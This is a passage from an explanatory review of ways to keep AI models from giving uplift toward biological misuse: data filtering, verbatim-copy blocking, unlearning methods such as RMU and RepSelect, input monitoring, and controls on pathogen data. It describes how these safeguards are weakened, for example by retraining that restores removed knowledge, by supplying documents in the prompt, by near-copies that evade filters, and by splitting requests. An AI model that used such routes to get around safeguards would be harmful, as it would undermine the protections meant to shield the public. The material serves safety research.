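O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing power isn't much of an obstacle, but they think getting the documents could be. The WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though they cover only harmless proxy knowledge. A collection of dangerous material might be much harder to assemble. They add that nobody knows how the effort put into such a collection relates to its effect.

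That obstacle hardly exists for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues retrained their filtered models on the removed proteins and restored nearly all of the lost performance. The highest cost was between $47 and $79, for a model with 3 billion parameters. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a barrier for much larger models.

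Rathi and Radford found that durability also depends on the kind of filtering. They measured how much medical text their largest models had to train on to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model did. The model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as much as a model after unlearning, but the one trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as much. *Deep Ignorance* reports a far larger advantage for document filtering, but the two studies differ in subject, measure and model size, so it is hard to know which result is more typical.

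This matters mainly for open-weight models. Someone who can use a model only through a company's website can't freely retrain it but can still give it a document.

### Answering from a supplied passage

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a filtered model can use information it never learned. They had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract came with the question, and so did the unfiltered model.

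Filtering removed facts from the models but left them able to use information in the prompt. Similarly, a model that has never encountered sourdough can still report how long the loaf should rise if the recipe is in the prompt. The researchers expect web search to weaken filtering for the same reason. A safeguard added after training stopped models from using the passage, but it failed once the researchers also trained the models further on the subject.

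This weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its model's parameters private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train one filtered model and let only trusted users connect it to a database of the removed material.

The test does not show that a filtered model with the right document is as helpful as an unfiltered one. Each answer was in the supplied abstract, so the model only had to find it. Troubleshooting also takes background knowledge, which a filter may have removed. Benchmarks that give the model a protocol to modify or troubleshoot would show whether filtered models are worse at these tasks, but none of these studies used one.

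### Teaching false information

If filtering out a subject protects a model, training it on false information might protect it better, because anyone retraining the model would first have to correct the errors. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by having a language model rewrite the papers on the subject in two ways. One set contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other replaced the advanced content with misplaced school-level facts about cells, which left the text close to nonsense. They then added these documents to the final phase of training.

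The false documents made the models slightly slower to relearn the subject by one measure, but overall they were no better than filtering alone and often raised scores on the test. The researchers had not expected this, since Anthropic had earlier implanted false beliefs in a model.

They offer two possible explanations. Even incorrect text about biology may have taught the models the field's vocabulary, which helps in guessing answers. And because each rewritten paper contained different errors, the models probably didn't learn any consistent false belief from them. Similarly, a model trained on one recipe in which salt speeds up fermentation and another in which it turns dough blue is unlikely to learn either claim.

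### Precise knowledge and general tendencies

Filtering works less well against toxic language. According to O'Brien and colleagues, two earlier studies found that models trained without toxic and harmful text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour, even after safety training. One of them, *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), suggests that a model may need some exposure to harmful behaviour in order to avoid it.

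O'Brien and colleagues propose that this applies only to tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. A tendency requires no special information, so any model that can write English can write an insult. Scientific knowledge is precise, and a model learns it from a small part of its training data, so removing that part can remove the knowledge.

To check this, they tested two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the unfiltered one to retrain into complying with harmful requests, and it was more likely to behave badly when the prompt contained examples of bad behaviour. The result fits the hypothesis, although the researchers caution that larger models may behave differently.

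Rathi and Radford found a related difference when they trained their medical models to refuse health questions. The model trained with placeholders refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it didn't start refusing ordinary requests. The researchers think the task was easy because the model only had to notice unfamiliar words. Consistent with this, the filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered ones, but they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Toxic text is harder to recognize this way because most of its words also occur in harmless text.

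Not every document filter made refusals easier, however. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests nearly as often as health questions.

Practical laboratory skill doesn't fit neatly into either category. The exact amount of flour in a recipe is precise knowledge that only a few documents may contain. Working out why a loaf failed also takes knowledge, but a model can learn that kind of reasoning from car repair manuals and programming forums as well as from cookbooks. If the hypothesis is right, filtering should work well at removing exact quantities and less well at removing troubleshooting skill, but no experiment has tested this directly.

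### Removing a subject or a list of procedures

All these studies removed a whole subject, not just procedures. *Deep Ignorance* defined its subject using a collection of 24,453 papers, and its strictest filter removed about 1,750 times as many documents over the two phases of training. The removed documents included explanations, reviews, news reports and a great deal of unrelated text. The scores could have fallen because the models lost facts, background understanding or instructions, and the studies can't separate these causes. They also didn't measure verbatim recall, so they offer no evidence that the removed ability depended on it.

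The protein study comes closest to comparing narrow and broad removal. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 650 million parameters on data from which they had removed either the proteins of viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the data) or all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%). The broad filter removed 42 times as much data as the narrow one, but the resulting drop in skill at predicting viral sequences was only about 60% larger.

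That result is weaker evidence for narrow deletion than it looks, because much of the effect came from a single family of viruses that the unfiltered models predicted unusually well and both filters removed. The narrow filter also had little effect on the models' skill with the families it left in. A protein model apparently has to learn each family from examples of that family, whereas text models can learn the same general method from many documents.

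Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* suggests that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method, including filtering and removable modules, can separate them cleanly. A developer would then have to either leave the ability in the model or remove much of the model's knowledge of ordinary biology, which would make it less useful to doctors and researchers.

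The studies also measured answers and predictions, not uplift. A fall from 36% to 24% on fill-in questions means that the model answers fewer of those questions correctly, but it doesn't show how many fewer novices would complete a task with the model's help. Nobody seems to have run a trial comparing participants who used a filtered model with participants who used an unfiltered one. Such a trial would need filtered models good enough to help at all, which those in *Deep Ignorance* probably aren't. The researchers skipped the usual separate stage of training in following instructions, and they didn't try to make the models competitive with others of their size. Maiwald and colleagues state that they measured capability with viral proteins, and that no benchmark yet translates such scores into biological risk.

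### What developers disclose

Rathi and Radford write that most leading AI companies already use some basic form of filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what developers had published by 2025 and found that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had specified precisely what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how they judged the results.

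Anthropic has since published more about its research. Chen and colleagues describe their classifiers, tests and results, but not the size of the model or the share of documents they removed. They also don't identify any released model that used the filter. Anthropic does say that it has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they remove. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of the genome model Evo 2 left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins and reported that its predictions of mutations became much worse for viral proteins but hardly changed for others. The data to remove was probably easier to describe in these cases, because biological databases label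 each sequence with the organism it comes from, while web pages have no such labels.

Developers have some reason not to publish a full list of what they removed, since it could guide someone looking for that material. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the removed documents. Publishing the share of data removed and the test scores before and after filtering would reveal much less and would let outsiders judge whether a filter had worked.

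## Can wording or knowledge be removed after training?

Developers can largely stop a model from reciting a text, but the model still keeps most of what it learned from the text. Removing that knowledge is harder. Some methods lower scores on hazardous-knowledge tests almost to the level of guessing, but further training often restores much of what seemed to be gone. Newer methods withstand further training better, though only in small experiments so far.

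### Filters that block exact copies

A developer can leave the model unchanged and check its output instead. In 2022, GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a stricter filter, built to test how well such blocking works. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether it would complete a run of ten tokens that is common in the training data. If so, the model must use a different token. To make the check fast enough, the researchers stored the common runs from about 800 gigabytes of text in a 1.6-gigabyte index. The filter occasionally blocks a harmless run by mistake, but it never misses a run stored in the index.

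Near-copies still got through the filter. When it blocked the next token of a memorized passage, the model often wrote a misspelling, different punctuation, or "&" instead of "and", then continued the original passage. Copilot's filter also missed copies with altered capitals or spacing. In models without a filter, up to half of the recalled passages were near-copies that an exact-match check would have missed.

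Exact matching also blocks the wrong part of a procedure. "Let the dough rise until it has doubled in size" is long and common enough for a filter to block, while "430 g of flour" is only a few tokens and too short to trigger it. A filtered recipe might therefore say "has grown to twice its size" and still give every quantity correctly.

### Training a model to paraphrase

Changing the model can reduce near-copies as well. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) collected 16,000 web passages that a model could continue almost exactly, and had another model paraphrase each one. They then trained the first model to favour the paraphrase y over the original x by minimizing

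loss = −log σ(β [log(P(y) / P₀(y)) − log(P(x) / P₀(x))])

P₀ is the probability before this training, and P is the current probability. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling factor. The loss falls when the paraphrase gains probability relative to the original.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. A passage counts as copied if more than half of the true continuation appears, in order, in the model's output. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

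| Further training | Web passages copied | Book passages copied | MMLU | Famous texts quoted on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | 15.6% | 64.0% | 26.5% |
| Unlearning the books | 28.2% | 0.4% | 63.9% | 17.0% |
| ParaPO | 21.6% | 1.6% | 61.2% | 1.5% |

Training the model to make the books' text less probable (unlearning) almost eliminated copying from those books but reduced copying from web text much less. ParaPO reduced both kinds of copying, although its training included none of the test passages. The method depended on training with passages the model had memorized; with randomly chosen passages, copying from books fell only to 12.6%.

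The drawback is that the model almost lost the ability to quote famous texts when asked. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a chat model to follow instructions that either allow or forbid copying. When copying was allowed, the model quoted nearly as well as before (27.5% against 28.0%). It copied 7.6% of web passages, instead of 19.9%, when copying was forbidden. The training cannot have erased the text, because the model could still quote it when allowed.

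ParaPO is useful for copyright, but it does little about dangerous instructions. It trains a model to give the same content in other words, and a paraphrased procedure still produces the same result.

### Leaving tokens out of training

Developers can also make recitation less likely from the start. Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, uses a technique called the goldfish loss. Ordinary training adjusts a model to predict every token, while the goldfish loss skips some:

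L = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

Gᵢ is 0 if training skips token i and 1 otherwise, and |G| is the number of tokens not skipped. Apertus skips 2% of tokens. The 50 tokens before each token determine whether training skips it, so it skips the same tokens in every exact copy of a passage. To recite a 500-token passage, the model has to guess about ten skipped tokens. If it guesses each correctly half the time, it gets all ten right about once in a thousand attempts.

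Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Apertus* by adding passages from public-domain books to the training data up to 128 times each. The overlap between the model's output and the true continuation stayed between 0.17 and 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as for passages the model had never seen.

There was no Apertus model trained in the ordinary way for comparison, but *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compares ordinary training with the goldfish loss in a smaller experiment. After 128 exposures, an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters scored above 0.95 on most passages, while models trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), a version of this loss that skips about half the tokens reduced exact recall in models with 70 and 405 billion parameters to roughly the level for unseen text.

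Apertus still largely reproduced 22 of the 10,672 test passages. All 22 came from famous works, such as Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution, that appear in many versions on the web. An extra line break is enough to change which tokens are skipped in training, so the model can learn from one copy the tokens it skipped in another. Recipe lists and tables also scored highly, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues attribute this to the model learning templates rather than memorizing particular texts.

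In principle, the protection is also weaker for short texts. If training skips 2% of tokens at random, a 50-token passage has a 36% chance of having no skipped tokens.

The technique is not meant to remove knowledge. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024), which introduced it, found that on most tests, models trained this way learned about as much as models trained normally. A model that never trains on the number in "use 430 g of flour" can still learn the amount from another sentence that mentions it.

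### Unlearning a memorized passage

A developer who finds that a finished model recites a passage can try to remove just that passage. Huang, Yang and Potts tested three ways to do this on a small model with 125 million parameters. Each passage had a 50-token opening, used as the prompt, and a 50-token ending, which the model had memorized. After unlearning, the researchers measured how much of the ending the model still produced from the original opening and from many slightly altered versions of it.

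| Unlearning method | Tokens recited from the original opening | Most recited from any altered opening |
|---|---|---|
| Training against the passage | 19 | 31 to 35 |
| The same, changing only a few parameters | 23 | 34 to 36 |
| Switching off selected parts of the model | 4 | 11 to 14 |

With the first two methods, the share of endings that the model could recite in full rose from 22% to 56%. The third method held up better, but the model often produced repetitive text instead. The test allowed many attempts with altered openings, so 56% is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary user would see.

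The explanation fits the earlier finding that models produce many memorized tokens by ordinary prediction. In a related experiment, a model that had never seen the passages correctly predicted about a quarter of their memorized tokens. Unlearning can't remove that ability without damaging the model's command of language. The rest of the recitation depended on fairly abstract features of the opening, so different words with a similar meaning could also trigger it.

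### Scoring wording and facts separately

A test that looks only for copied wording can miss knowledge that remains. *MUSE* (2024), an unlearning benchmark, therefore scores the two separately, using news articles and books. To test verbatim memory, it gives the model the beginning of a passage to continue. To test factual memory, it asks the model questions about the passage. A language model writes these questions, which must not be answerable from common knowledge, and each answer is a short phrase from the text. For a bread recipe, a typical question would be how much flour it uses. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) lists six criteria for *MUSE*, which include privacy and whether the model keeps its other abilities.

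The two memory scores can support opposite conclusions. The recipe passage in the earlier example has 45 tokens, five of them quantities, and there is one question about each quantity.

| What the model produces | Verbatim score | Factual score |
|---|---|---|
| The original wording with all five quantities wrong | 0.89 | 0 |
| New wording with all five quantities right | Low | 1 |

Only the second model can tell someone how to make the bread, but a developer who checked just the verbatim score would worry about the first.

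ParaPO and the goldfish loss both greatly reduced copying while general knowledge changed little. This is weaker evidence than a *MUSE* comparison would give, because tests such as MMLU don't cover the passages the model had copied. Combined scores, such as the single final score *GROM* (2026) uses to rank unlearning methods on *MUSE*, don't show whether a method removed the wording, the facts or both.

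*MUSE* is limited as a safety test because it doesn't check whether further training brings the knowledge back, as Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) point out in *RepSelect*. Researchers also add the texts to the model shortly before removing them, and knowledge added this way may be easier to remove permanently than knowledge from the original training.

### Redirecting a model's internal activity

Methods for removing a whole subject often change a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading the prompt and producing the next token. Li and colleagues developed one such method alongside the WMDP test. An early version, CUT, compared the model's activations when the prompt described it as a novice in a subject with those when the prompt described it as an expert. Training then moved the activations for hazardous text in the novice direction. The better-known version, Representation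 Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), moves them in a random direction instead.

Both versions minimize a sum of two terms:

loss = ‖activations on hazardous text − target‖² + α ‖activations on ordinary text − original activations‖²

The first term disrupts the model's computations on text about the subject, the second preserves its other computations, and α sets the balance between them. Circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, is similar, but it makes the activations for harmful content perpendicular to their original direction, so later layers no longer receive the signal they would normally use.

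Li and colleagues published these results for CUT. Guessing would score 25% on both tests.

| Model | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 65.5% | 29.3% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Yi 34B | 76.3% | 30.9% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

The models did about as badly on 122 questions that the researchers had judged too sensitive to publish, so the effect wasn't limited to the public test. But CUT also removed knowledge of introductory virology, which students and doctors need.

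Li and colleagues also tested whether the knowledge was still inside the models by training simple classifiers on the models' activations. The classifiers picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance, which the researchers took as evidence that the method did more than hide the information.

The scores give some reason for doubt. Even the strictly filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* would score about 40% on the full WMDP-Bio test by using clues in the questions, so a score of 29% after CUT is lower than missing knowledge alone would explain. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that CUT disrupted the models' handling of anything that resembled the subject. Li and colleagues also found that an unlearned model produced gibberish when they tried to force it to answer.

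*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one model complied with 91.4% fewer hazardous requests after unlearning, but its score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The paper concludes that its method mainly steers the model towards refusing and leaves the facts in place. In another model, the score fell substantially, but so did general knowledge.

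### Knowledge that comes back

In 2024 Deeb and Roger tested with harmless knowledge whether unlearning erases what a model knows. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), they found that a model that had unlearned the business questions in MMLU could answer them again after further training on unrelated subjects such as chemistry. Training on chemistry doesn't supply the answers to business questions, so the answers must still have been in the model. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) also concludes from this and other studies that substantial information may remain in the parameters after unlearning.

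Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model's outputs can't prove knowledge has been removed, even if they match those of a model that never had it. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost identical outputs in both languages. The bilingual model appeared to have forgotten Korean, but when the researchers trained both models on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model. The same happened when they tried to remove multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract.

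Lee and colleagues note that recent studies, including one by Che and colleagues (2025), therefore judge unlearning mainly by how well it withstands further training. Most methods do badly. RMU and two others suppressed Korean or arithmetic at first, but the models quickly relearned them. Circuit breaking, the added safeguard in *Deep Ignorance*, also failed after further training on the subject.

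How much this matters depends on who can retrain the model. Li and colleagues intended their method for companies that keep their models' parameters private. Such a company can repeat the unlearning after a customer trains the model further and before anyone uses the result. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this for copies that other people retrain, and even a well-meaning user who adapts the model to a new subject might bring some of the knowledge back.

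### Attempts at lasting removal

Lee and colleagues found a remedy in distillation, in which a new model, the student, learns by imitating the outputs of an existing one. An unlearned model still holds the suppressed knowledge in its parameters but no longer shows it in its outputs, so a student that starts from random parameters has no way to acquire it. These students learned Korean much more slowly than the unlearned models they imitated, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

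Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it:

new parameters = (1 − a) × unlearned parameters + a × b × random noise

The larger a is, the less of the old model remains, and b sets the strength of the noise. The damaged model is then trained to imitate the undamaged one. More damage made the removal more durable but took more computing power to repair. At its strongest, the method was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computing power. It required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

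The results were weaker on WMDP, with a 2-billion-parameter model. Relearning was slower, but MMLU scores were nearly 5% lower, and other methods offered a similar tradeoff. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used 0.015% as much text as was in its original training data.

*DUET* (2026) also uses distillation. Instructions to avoid the subject of Harry Potter lowered a model's score on questions about the books from 40 to 4.5, but another instruction cancelling the first raised it back to 37.6. A student model trained to imitate the instructed model scored 6.0, and 7.3 after the same cancellation. The training therefore built the behaviour into the student's parameters, but resisting an instruction is a much easier test than resisting further training.

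Sondej and colleagues make the strongest claim of lasting removal without retraining a whole model. They argue that most unlearning fails because it changes the wrong features. The features that vary most across hazardous biology texts represent things that harmless texts share, such as the topic of viruses or even the word "the". Changing these features damages the model's other abilities, and later training easily reverses the changes. Their method, RepSelect, concentrates on narrower features that are specific to the hazardous texts and leaves the broad ones mostly unchanged.

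After unlearning with RepSelect, Llama 3.1 8B assigned an average probability of 0.017 to the tokens of correct answers to biology questions. Further training on related questions raised this only to 0.033. Across 15 combinations of models and subjects, the reduction that remained after further training was at least four times as large with RepSelect as with any of five established methods, including RMU. MMLU scores stayed within 1% to 2% of the original.

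The comparison favors RepSelect less than it appears to, because every method had to keep its side effects under the same strict limit, and under that limit RMU hardly reduced the biology knowledge in the first place. RepSelect removed more knowledge for the same damage, but the other methods' low scores are not all due to knowledge returning. The durability test was also fairly small. Sondej and colleagues retrained their models on a few hundred short texts, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models with up to 300 million tokens. Nobody seems to have tested RepSelect at that scale, so it is too early to say that it can replace filtering for open-weight models.

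## How much does removal reduce uplift when the information is available elsewhere?

Removal probably reduces uplift most when a text is hard to find and the model can't retrieve it, and may reduce it very little when a single search would find the text. The evidence for both claims is indirect, because there seem to have been no uplift trials with filtered models.

### The argument that removal achieves little

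A document removed from the training data is still available in libraries and on websites. Anyone who finds it can paste it into the prompt, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered questions well when the prompt included the relevant text.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even perfect removal can't stop a user from putting the knowledge back through the prompt. In their example, a model has learned to define animals by simple features. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. Suppose a developer removes the tiger so completely that the model is the same as one that was never trained on the concept. A user can still write that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can then answer questions about tigers. Removing "big" and "striped" as well would prevent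 this, but it would also ruin the model's knowledge of zebras.

A model may also reconstruct what the developer removed. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that developers can delete particular documents, but not the knowledge that a model pieces together from many harmless ones. Preventing this might require removing all of high-school chemistry. Their most concrete example is CommonCanvas, an image generator that was trained only on freely licensed pictures but can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse. However, those pictures included people's own photographs of the character, so the model learned from near-copies that had been overlooked rather than by combining unrelated facts.

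These arguments establish that removal can't guarantee anything about a model's output. They don't show how often a real user would get around it, and *UnUnlearning* reports no experiment. The concept of a tiger is easy to restore because its definition takes one line and the user already knows it, whereas a novice who needs a ten-page procedure doesn't know what to type.

### Marginal risk

Researchers on both sides of this debate use the same yardstick. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define the marginal risk of open-weight models as the extra risk they create beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. To assess it, they recommend six steps:

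1. Describe the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete, including the one on biosecurity. They stress that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself that open-weight models make society less safe. On biosecurity, they note that a model's accurate answers about pathogens may only repeat what is already on the internet, and they cite the two early studies that found no significant benefit over internet access. Models have since produced large gains over internet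 access on computer-based tasks, so the availability of information online no longer rules out uplift from a model.

The same comparison can show what removal achieves. Suppose only one recipe produces a certain loaf. Among people who have the recipe, 40% succeed when they work alone and 60% succeed when a model helps them. The unfiltered model knows the recipe, but the filtered one can use it only if someone supplies it or a search finds it. The table gives successes per 100 people.

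| Situation | No model | Filtered model | Unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 people can find the recipe | 12 | 18 | 60 |
| The same, but the model can search the web and finds it for 90 people | 12 | 54 | 60 |
| Everyone can find the recipe | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Removing the recipe prevents 42 successes when it is hard to find elsewhere, six when the model can search for it, and none when everyone already has it. In the last case, the model still adds 20 successes because it helps people use the recipe. A text's availability is therefore a good reason not to rely on removal, but it is weak evidence that the model is harmless.

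The table assumes that the filtered model is as good at explaining a recipe as the unfiltered one. If the developer removed so much about baking that the model's help raised the success rate only to 50%, removal would prevent ten successes even when everyone had the recipe. This is a reason to filter out a whole subject instead of a list of procedures, though a broader filter also makes the model less useful to ordinary bakers.

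Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that marginal risk alone can't decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of release and unforeseen dangers. Marginal risk also depends on what the comparison includes. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, accept that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is cheap and accessible elsewhere, but share the Frontier Model Forum's concern that small increases can add up. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, so each increase is permanent. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models.

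### Finding the text and using it

Defenders of removal reply that a novice can't necessarily find information just because it is public. Anthropic makes this point when explaining its concern about biology, describing the internet as cluttered with contradictory and misleading material. A person has to choose between sources, notice what each one leaves out and combine them.

How much skill it takes to find the information elsewhere depends on the task. In one computer-based trial, the models' advantage disappeared when both groups received the key paper, which suggests that finding the paper had been a large part of the difficulty. By contrast, in a 2024 laboratory pilot that Anthropic ran with eight people and fairly basic protocols, even participants with only the internet did surprisingly well. Routine procedures may be so easy to find that removing them from a model does little to reduce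 uplift.

If a filtered model has no search tool, the user has to do this work, whether the model runs on a company's servers or on the user's own computer. An agent with web search can do much of it for them. O'Brien and colleagues respond that such an agent probably offers limited uplift, because a person could use the same search tool directly. That argument is convincing when a single page contains the answer, but less so when the answer is spread over 20 papers or when the person finds the right page and can't follow it. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who already has a recipe from another source and needs a model only to explain its finer points.

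However, a filtered agent may be worse at searching, because knowing something about the subject helps in picking the best of several conflicting procedures. The *Deep Ignorance* test couldn't measure this disadvantage because it supplied the right abstract.

### Monitoring what people supply

A hosted model runs on the company's servers, so the user has to send the company any text the model is missing. Anthropic uses classifiers that check inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of harmful information, and its staff also look for signs of misuse. Removal can make this monitoring more effective, because a user who has to paste in a dangerous document gives the classifier much more to recognise than a short question to an unfiltered model might.

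Monitoring does catch some people. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) mentions five cases that Anthropic had recently disclosed. The users had concealed which country they were in and wanted Claude to help them enhance a pathogen or toxin. But a company can't tell from the cases it detects how many it missed. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to filter prompts and answers however well removal works. They expect these filters to have limits too, because whether a request is harmful often depends on its context. A user could also split a document into pieces that each look innocent.

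Bogen and colleagues add that a filter has to contain some information about whatever it blocks. If a company removes a subject from its main model but still wants to recognise it in prompts, another part of its system has to contain some information about that subject.

None of this protects an open-weight model, because the developer can't see what people type into their own copies. A company that hosts an agent can check the user's messages and the web pages the agent retrieves, but nobody checks either when someone attaches a search tool to an open-weight model at home.

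### The cost of retraining

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can also train it on the missing subject. The cost of that training matters because developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's parameters, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues infer from the cost of the WMDP benchmark, which was more than $200,000, that a good set of training documents might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a good deal of expert time.

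This obstacle is weak because only one group has to overcome it. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The obstacle also matters mainly for large bodies of knowledge, because someone who has found a single procedure can put it in the prompt instead of training the model on it.

Coding agents may also reduce the skill required. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black conclude that filtering alone is increasingly brittle for specialised biological models, and recommend securing hazardous new datasets instead of relying on the difficulty of programming. A company that hosts a model can inspect the data customers upload for retraining, or not allow retraining at all, so the cost of that data matters much less for hosted models.

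### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

Information is much easier to contain before publication. The best-known attempt to do this began in 2011, when two research groups submitted papers on the transmission of H5N1, a bird flu virus, to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

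Supporters of withholding argued that a pandemic could harm the whole world, that few people needed the details urgently, and that nobody could take them back after publication. Opponents replied that health officials needed the findings to watch for dangerous changes in the virus and to prepare vaccines. They also doubted that withholding would succeed, because one of the lead researchers had already described the work at a conference and other specialists might be able to reconstruct the methods from the conclusions. The point about reconstruction is much like the argument that a model can rebuild what a developer has removed.

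The board reversed its position in March 2012, after seeing revised papers. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing one in full, and by 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the methods and results of the other after further changes. It had concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and it had heard new evidence that the details could improve surveillance. It also gave weight to international cooperation, since countries share information about flu expecting to learn from it. Officials had also not found a workable way to give the details to everyone with a legitimate need and no one else. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

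The case shows that an advisory board can't restrict information selectively unless a system for sharing it already exists. It leaves open whether withholding can ever work, because no one tried it for long.

### Restricting new biological data

Several proposals from 2026 would create such a system for data. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on biological data after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) then proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest level covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Controls get stricter as the data become more likely to give an AI model abilities that could contribute to a pandemic. A shorter policy article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, presents the case to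 a wider audience.

Researchers would work with especially sensitive data in a secure computing environment. They would send their programs to the data, and only results that passed a check could leave. The parameters of any model trained on the most hazardous material would have to stay inside. Health researchers in England and the United States already analyse patient records in a similar way, though not for large-scale AI training.

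The proposal covers only newly created data. People have already copied the existing data around the world, so restricting it now would inconvenience honest researchers without keeping it from anyone determined to get it. New data can also matter more than old text, because nobody can look up or reconstruct measurements that haven't been made yet. Righetti and colleagues illustrate the value of data with AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They estimate that training it cost about $1 million in 2021 and could cost as little as $50,000 in 2026, whereas the public database behind it took decades and about $12 billion to build. According to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a National Academies report, good datasets are scarce in most areas of biology.

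These proposals mainly concern measurements for specialised biological models. They would do little to stop a chatbot from reciting or paraphrasing a procedure from an old journal. They also assume that dangerous abilities depend on particular kinds of data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models make useful predictions from genetic sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the levels if models could learn enough from sequences.

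It is also unclear how much data the controls should cover. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, proposes similar tiers for the tools themselves but leaves open whether controlling data on human pathogens would be enough or whether controls would have to extend further. Tiers offer less protection against insiders, who, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out, can bypass checks on identity and authorisation.

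The 2012 objection about surveillance applies here too. A blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), discusses how the levels would have worked early in that pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That should help once officials have recognised the outbreak, but researchers may need the data earlier, to find out whether there is one.

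Enforcement could begin with conditions on research grants and later become a mandatory federal system. Pannu and Bloomfield discuss both options in the interview *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*. American laboratories currently produce most of the higher-tier data, so US rules could cover much of it, but only until laboratories elsewhere make the same measurements.
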